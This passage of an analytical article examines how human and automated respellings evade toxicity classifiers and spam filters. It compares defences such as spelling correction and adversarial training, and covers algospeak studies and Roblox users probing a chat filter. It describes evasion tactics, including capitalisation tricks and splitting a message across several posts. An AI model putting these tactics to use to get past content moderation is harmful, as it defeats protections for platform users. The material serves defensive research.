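| TextBugger | 81% | 81% | 66% |
| VIPER (accents and similar characters) | 54% | 9% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug (look-alikes) | 51% | 4% | 2% |

Two simple rules stopped nearly all the attacks of the last two kinds, which exploit closed families. The same rules did nothing against human respellings, and adding a neural spelling corrector lowered the respellings' success rate by only 7.5 points, half the reduction it achieved against TextBugger. Le and colleagues attribute this to the variety of human spelling, which follows no fixed rules, whereas TextBugger and the corrector both work from a small set of typical changes.

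That explanation seems only partly right. On BERT, the corrector lowered the success of human and TextBugger respellings equally, by 12 points. The whole difference comes from RoBERTa, where it lowered the success of human respellings by 3 points and TextBugger's by 18. Unlike RoBERTa, this version of BERT ignores capitalization, and people often capitalize part of a word to bring out another word inside it, as in "democRATs". Much of the apparent resistance to spelling correction may therefore come from capital letters, which one line of code can convert to lower case.

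### Training on what people write

For adversarial training, Le and colleagues assumed that the defender can't see the attacker's collection, so they built a second one from 34 million news comments. They trained BERT on the original texts and on copies respelt using this second collection. They also trained a small neural network that receives only the sound code of each word. The table again shows average attack success.

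| Classifier | Human respellings | Human and TextBugger respellings combined |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 75% | 89% |
| BERT with rules and spelling corrector | 63% | 83% |
| BERT trained on collected respellings | 35% | 70% |
| Network that reads sound codes | 10% | 87% |

Training on one set of human respellings more than halved the success of an attack that drew on another set. This is encouraging for static defences, because the attacker chose the most damaging respelling for each text. The defence did much worse when the attacker could also use TextBugger's changes.

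Sound-alikes are an open family, but the network that reads sound codes still withstood nine attacks in ten because most human respellings leave the sound code unchanged. TextBugger's edits often change how a word sounds, and once the attacker could use them, the network was hardly better than ordinary BERT. The robust encodings described earlier have the same strength and weakness.

A test on 200 toxic comments compared the BERT trained on human respellings with Perspective, the commercial toxicity detector from Google and its sister company Jigsaw. The program respelt words at random instead of searching for the most damaging change. Perspective's precision fell from 0.95 on unaltered comments to 0.90 with a quarter of the text respelt and 0.82 with half. The BERT stayed fairly steady, and its advantage over Perspective ranged from 3% to 14%. Perspective's precision fell to 0.12 under a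 targeted attack that used both kinds of respelling.

"Precision" normally means the share of flagged comments that really are toxic. If all 200 comments were toxic, that share would always be 100%, so these figures are probably the share of toxic comments that each system recognised. In that case, they don't measure false alarms. A classifier that had learned to treat odd spelling as suspicious, as GPT-4o-mini seemed to after fine-tuning on ten examples, would also have done well on this test.

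### Are human respellings more varied?

People use more kinds of changes than most attack programs do. They stretch words ("dirrrty"), put hyphens in them, replace letters with emojis and vary the capitalization, sometimes all in one comment. But they seem to settle on fewer spellings of any given word than the programs do.

Le and colleagues took a list of more than 3,000 offensive words and generated every respelling each method allows. TextBugger produced about 152,000, roughly 50 per word, and only 7% of them appeared anywhere in the 34 million news comments. For VIPER and DeepWordBug, the share was below 0.3%. The human collection had about 29,000 respellings for the same list, fewer than 10 per word, and 56% of them appeared. The human collection had an advantage because its sources already included other news comments, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

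In a stricter count on Reddit, which covered only five insults, 266 of the 323 human respellings had each been used by at least 50 different people, compared with 126 of TextBugger's 244. TextBugger's changes therefore look less artificial than the news comments suggest, at least for very common insults.

Repetition makes sense if the writer wants an audience. A hashtag works only if other people search for the same string, which is presumably why Instagram users taught each other the new ones. Readers also understood the human spellings better. When Le and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two altered texts kept the original meaning, they preferred human respellings to TextBugger's with an average score of 0.82, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

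Repeated spellings help defenders because recent posts from the platform will contain the common ones. When models were trained on such posts, RoCBert had hardly any advantage over ordinary models on real messages. Rare spellings remain a problem, since about 44% of the human respellings in the news test did not appear in the second collection, despite its size.

These counts come from people who comment and argue. A spammer using a program doesn't need other spammers to adopt a spelling, and may well use look-alike characters that hardly any commenter would type.

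### What email filters did about it

Spammers respelled words long before social media had moderation models. They broke words up with punctuation, as Dalvi and colleagues describe, and also replaced letters with digits and symbols. A filter that scores individual words has no score for a spelling it has never seen. Filter builders responded with patterns for common respellings and programs that tried to decode the intended word.

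Email providers came to give more weight to evidence other than a message's wording. They look at the past behaviour of the sending server and domain, check whether the message comes from the address shown, follow its links and count how many recipients report it. Respelling a word changes none of this, so a spammer with a bad reputation has to find a new domain or new machines, which takes more money and time than changing a spelling.

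Sender reputation is easy to check and also works on messages that consist of a single image, so the shift doesn't prove that decoding words had failed. But it does mean that a test of text alone can understate how well a complete filter works. Salman and colleagues sent their spam from a new SIM card to keep sender reputation from helping the filters. The filters might have blocked more of it if the number had already sent thousands of such messages.

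### Algospeak: respellings and substitute words

"Algospeak" is a popular name for the language people use to keep a platform's algorithms from hiding or removing their posts. It includes character variants, such as "seggs" for "sex", which change the spelling but keep the sound. It also includes word substitutions, such as "unalive" for "kill", which a spelling corrector cannot reverse because nothing is misspelt.

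Substitute words appear to be more common. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 620,045 posts about video games, about 44% of them from communities around romance games made mainly for women. From the posts that a language model classified as toxic, they extracted 4,013 different toxic expressions on the Chinese platform Weibo and 606 on Reddit.

| Kind of expression | Weibo | Reddit |
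|---|---|---|
| Slang and memes | 26.49% | 16.17% |
| Abbreviations | 6.58% | 5.11% |
| Characters replaced by similar sounds, shapes or symbols | 5.03% | 0.33% |
| Emojis | 1.79% | 1.16% |

The third row, the closest to character variants, amounts to about 200 expressions on Weibo and 2 on Reddit. The percentages count each expression once, however often people used it. They are also lower bounds, because the count leaves out posts that the language model missed, and it would be most likely to miss the best respellings. Zhang and colleagues note that slang can also mark someone as a member of a group, so it isn't always a disguise.

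*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found coded terms in at least 11.05% of 1,755 harmful videos recommended to teenagers on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai. The terms fell into only 13 types, and the study describes them as stable expressions that the community shares. A word list could cover such terms while they remain in use, but many are ordinary words, so the list would also flag innocent sentences.

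*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models find both sorts of disguise. Two people labelled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky and found coded language in 44.8% of them. The sample deliberately included posts with known coded terms, so this figure isn't an estimate of how common coded language is. The researchers then asked GPT-5.4 to find the coded posts, with and without a description of eleven ways to encode a meaning. The table shows the share it found for four of those ways.

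| How the post hides a word | Without the description | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Similar sound | 64.7% | 76.4% |
| Abbreviation or other short form | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| Existing word or sign with a new meaning | 56.2% | 71.1% |

Of these four, the model was best at finding altered spelling, the kind of disguise that adversarial training and spelling correction are meant to handle, though it found a few of the other seven kinds more often. The description lists mechanisms rather than words, so it doesn't need updating each time someone coins a term in a familiar way. Firoozfar and colleagues acknowledge that a new mechanism would still require an update. About 15% of the coded expressions combined several mechanisms, which suggests that a good deal of the apparent novelty comes from recombining mechanisms.

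Two older kinds of classifier, trained on some coded terms and tested on others, reached about 68% accuracy, compared with 55% for labelling every post "not coded". This seems to show a static defence failing on words it hasn't seen, though these simple classifiers might not have done much better on familiar terms.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* found that heavier disguise made messages harder to detect but also made the disguised terms harder to understand. The test used language models instead of human readers, who may lose the meaning at a different level of disguise.

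### Respelling for a filter that may not exist

In August 2026, Hindustan Times described how Tanaya Narendra, an Indian doctor who teaches sexual health on Instagram, came to write "seggs" in her subtitles. Meta had told her that it would no longer recommend her account to people who didn't follow it, and had flagged several of her videos for sexual content. Some form of moderation had certainly affected her, but it is much less clear whether the spelling in her subtitles had anything to do with it, or whether writing "seggs" helps. Creators have no official list of acceptable words, and many change their language before any moderation has affected their posts.

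*They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (Calhoun and Fawcett, 2023) also describes TikTok creators avoiding words that *may* be censored. Calhoun and Fawcett see this as a response to moderation that falls hardest on marginalised users. Some of the substitutes are now used even where there is no algorithm to avoid. According to Scientific American, people now say "unalive" offline.

A new spelling is poor evidence that someone has beaten a filter, because the writer may be guessing, joking or copying other people. Counting new spellings on a platform shows how inventive its users are, but determining whether a defence failed requires knowing how it handled both the original word and the respelling.

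Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, comes closer to providing this. Its chat filter replaces blocked text with hash signs that everyone can see. Kaushik, Hasan and two co-authors (2026) recorded about 2 million messages from four games for *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*. The filter had masked all or part of about 88,000 of them. They then read 12,612 messages surrounding the masked ones, from 94 users whose messages the filter had repeatedly blocked.

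These users often tried again immediately. Some respelt the word or used a code word, and some tested one form after another and commented on the results. The most common response was to spread the meaning over several short messages, which defeats a corrector or classifier that looks at one message at a time, however well it handles spelling. This is direct evidence that ordinary people with no technical access can learn what a filter allows, one of the five premises behind the arms-race argument. The observations don't give a success rate, because the researchers picked users with many masked messages, and most people in the games may not have tried again.

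### How fast platforms update, and what it costs

The best measure of a platform's speed would be the time between the first use of a new spelling and the day the platform blocks it. Platforms could calculate this from their own records, but outside researchers have to rely on indirect signs. Gerrard, citing earlier research, reports that the lists of banned eating-disorder terms varied from day to day. In 2016, four years after Instagram's first bans, De Choudhury said that a search still returned dozens of unblocked variants. These reports are compatible, because a platform that adds exact strings every day may still fall behind a community that invents them faster.

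Updating a word list takes little work if someone only has to approve new terms, but retraining a classifier requires labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues labelled 4,308 posts by hand just to test their detectors, and Kaushik and Hasan's team labelled almost 100,000 chat messages. Even then, the best language model in the Roblox study found only 72.4% of the unsafe material.

Computing costs also limit what a platform can do with each message. Kaushik and Hasan recommend simple pattern matching with regularly updated lists of respelt words, since it may catch them more reliably than a language model and needs less time and computing power. Following whole conversations would deal with messages split into pieces, but they doubt a platform could afford this for millions of users at once. A few accounts produced most of the masked messages, so Kaushik and Hasan suggest keeping the slower,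 more capable model for people the filter has already blocked many times, and sharing the record of those blocks between games.
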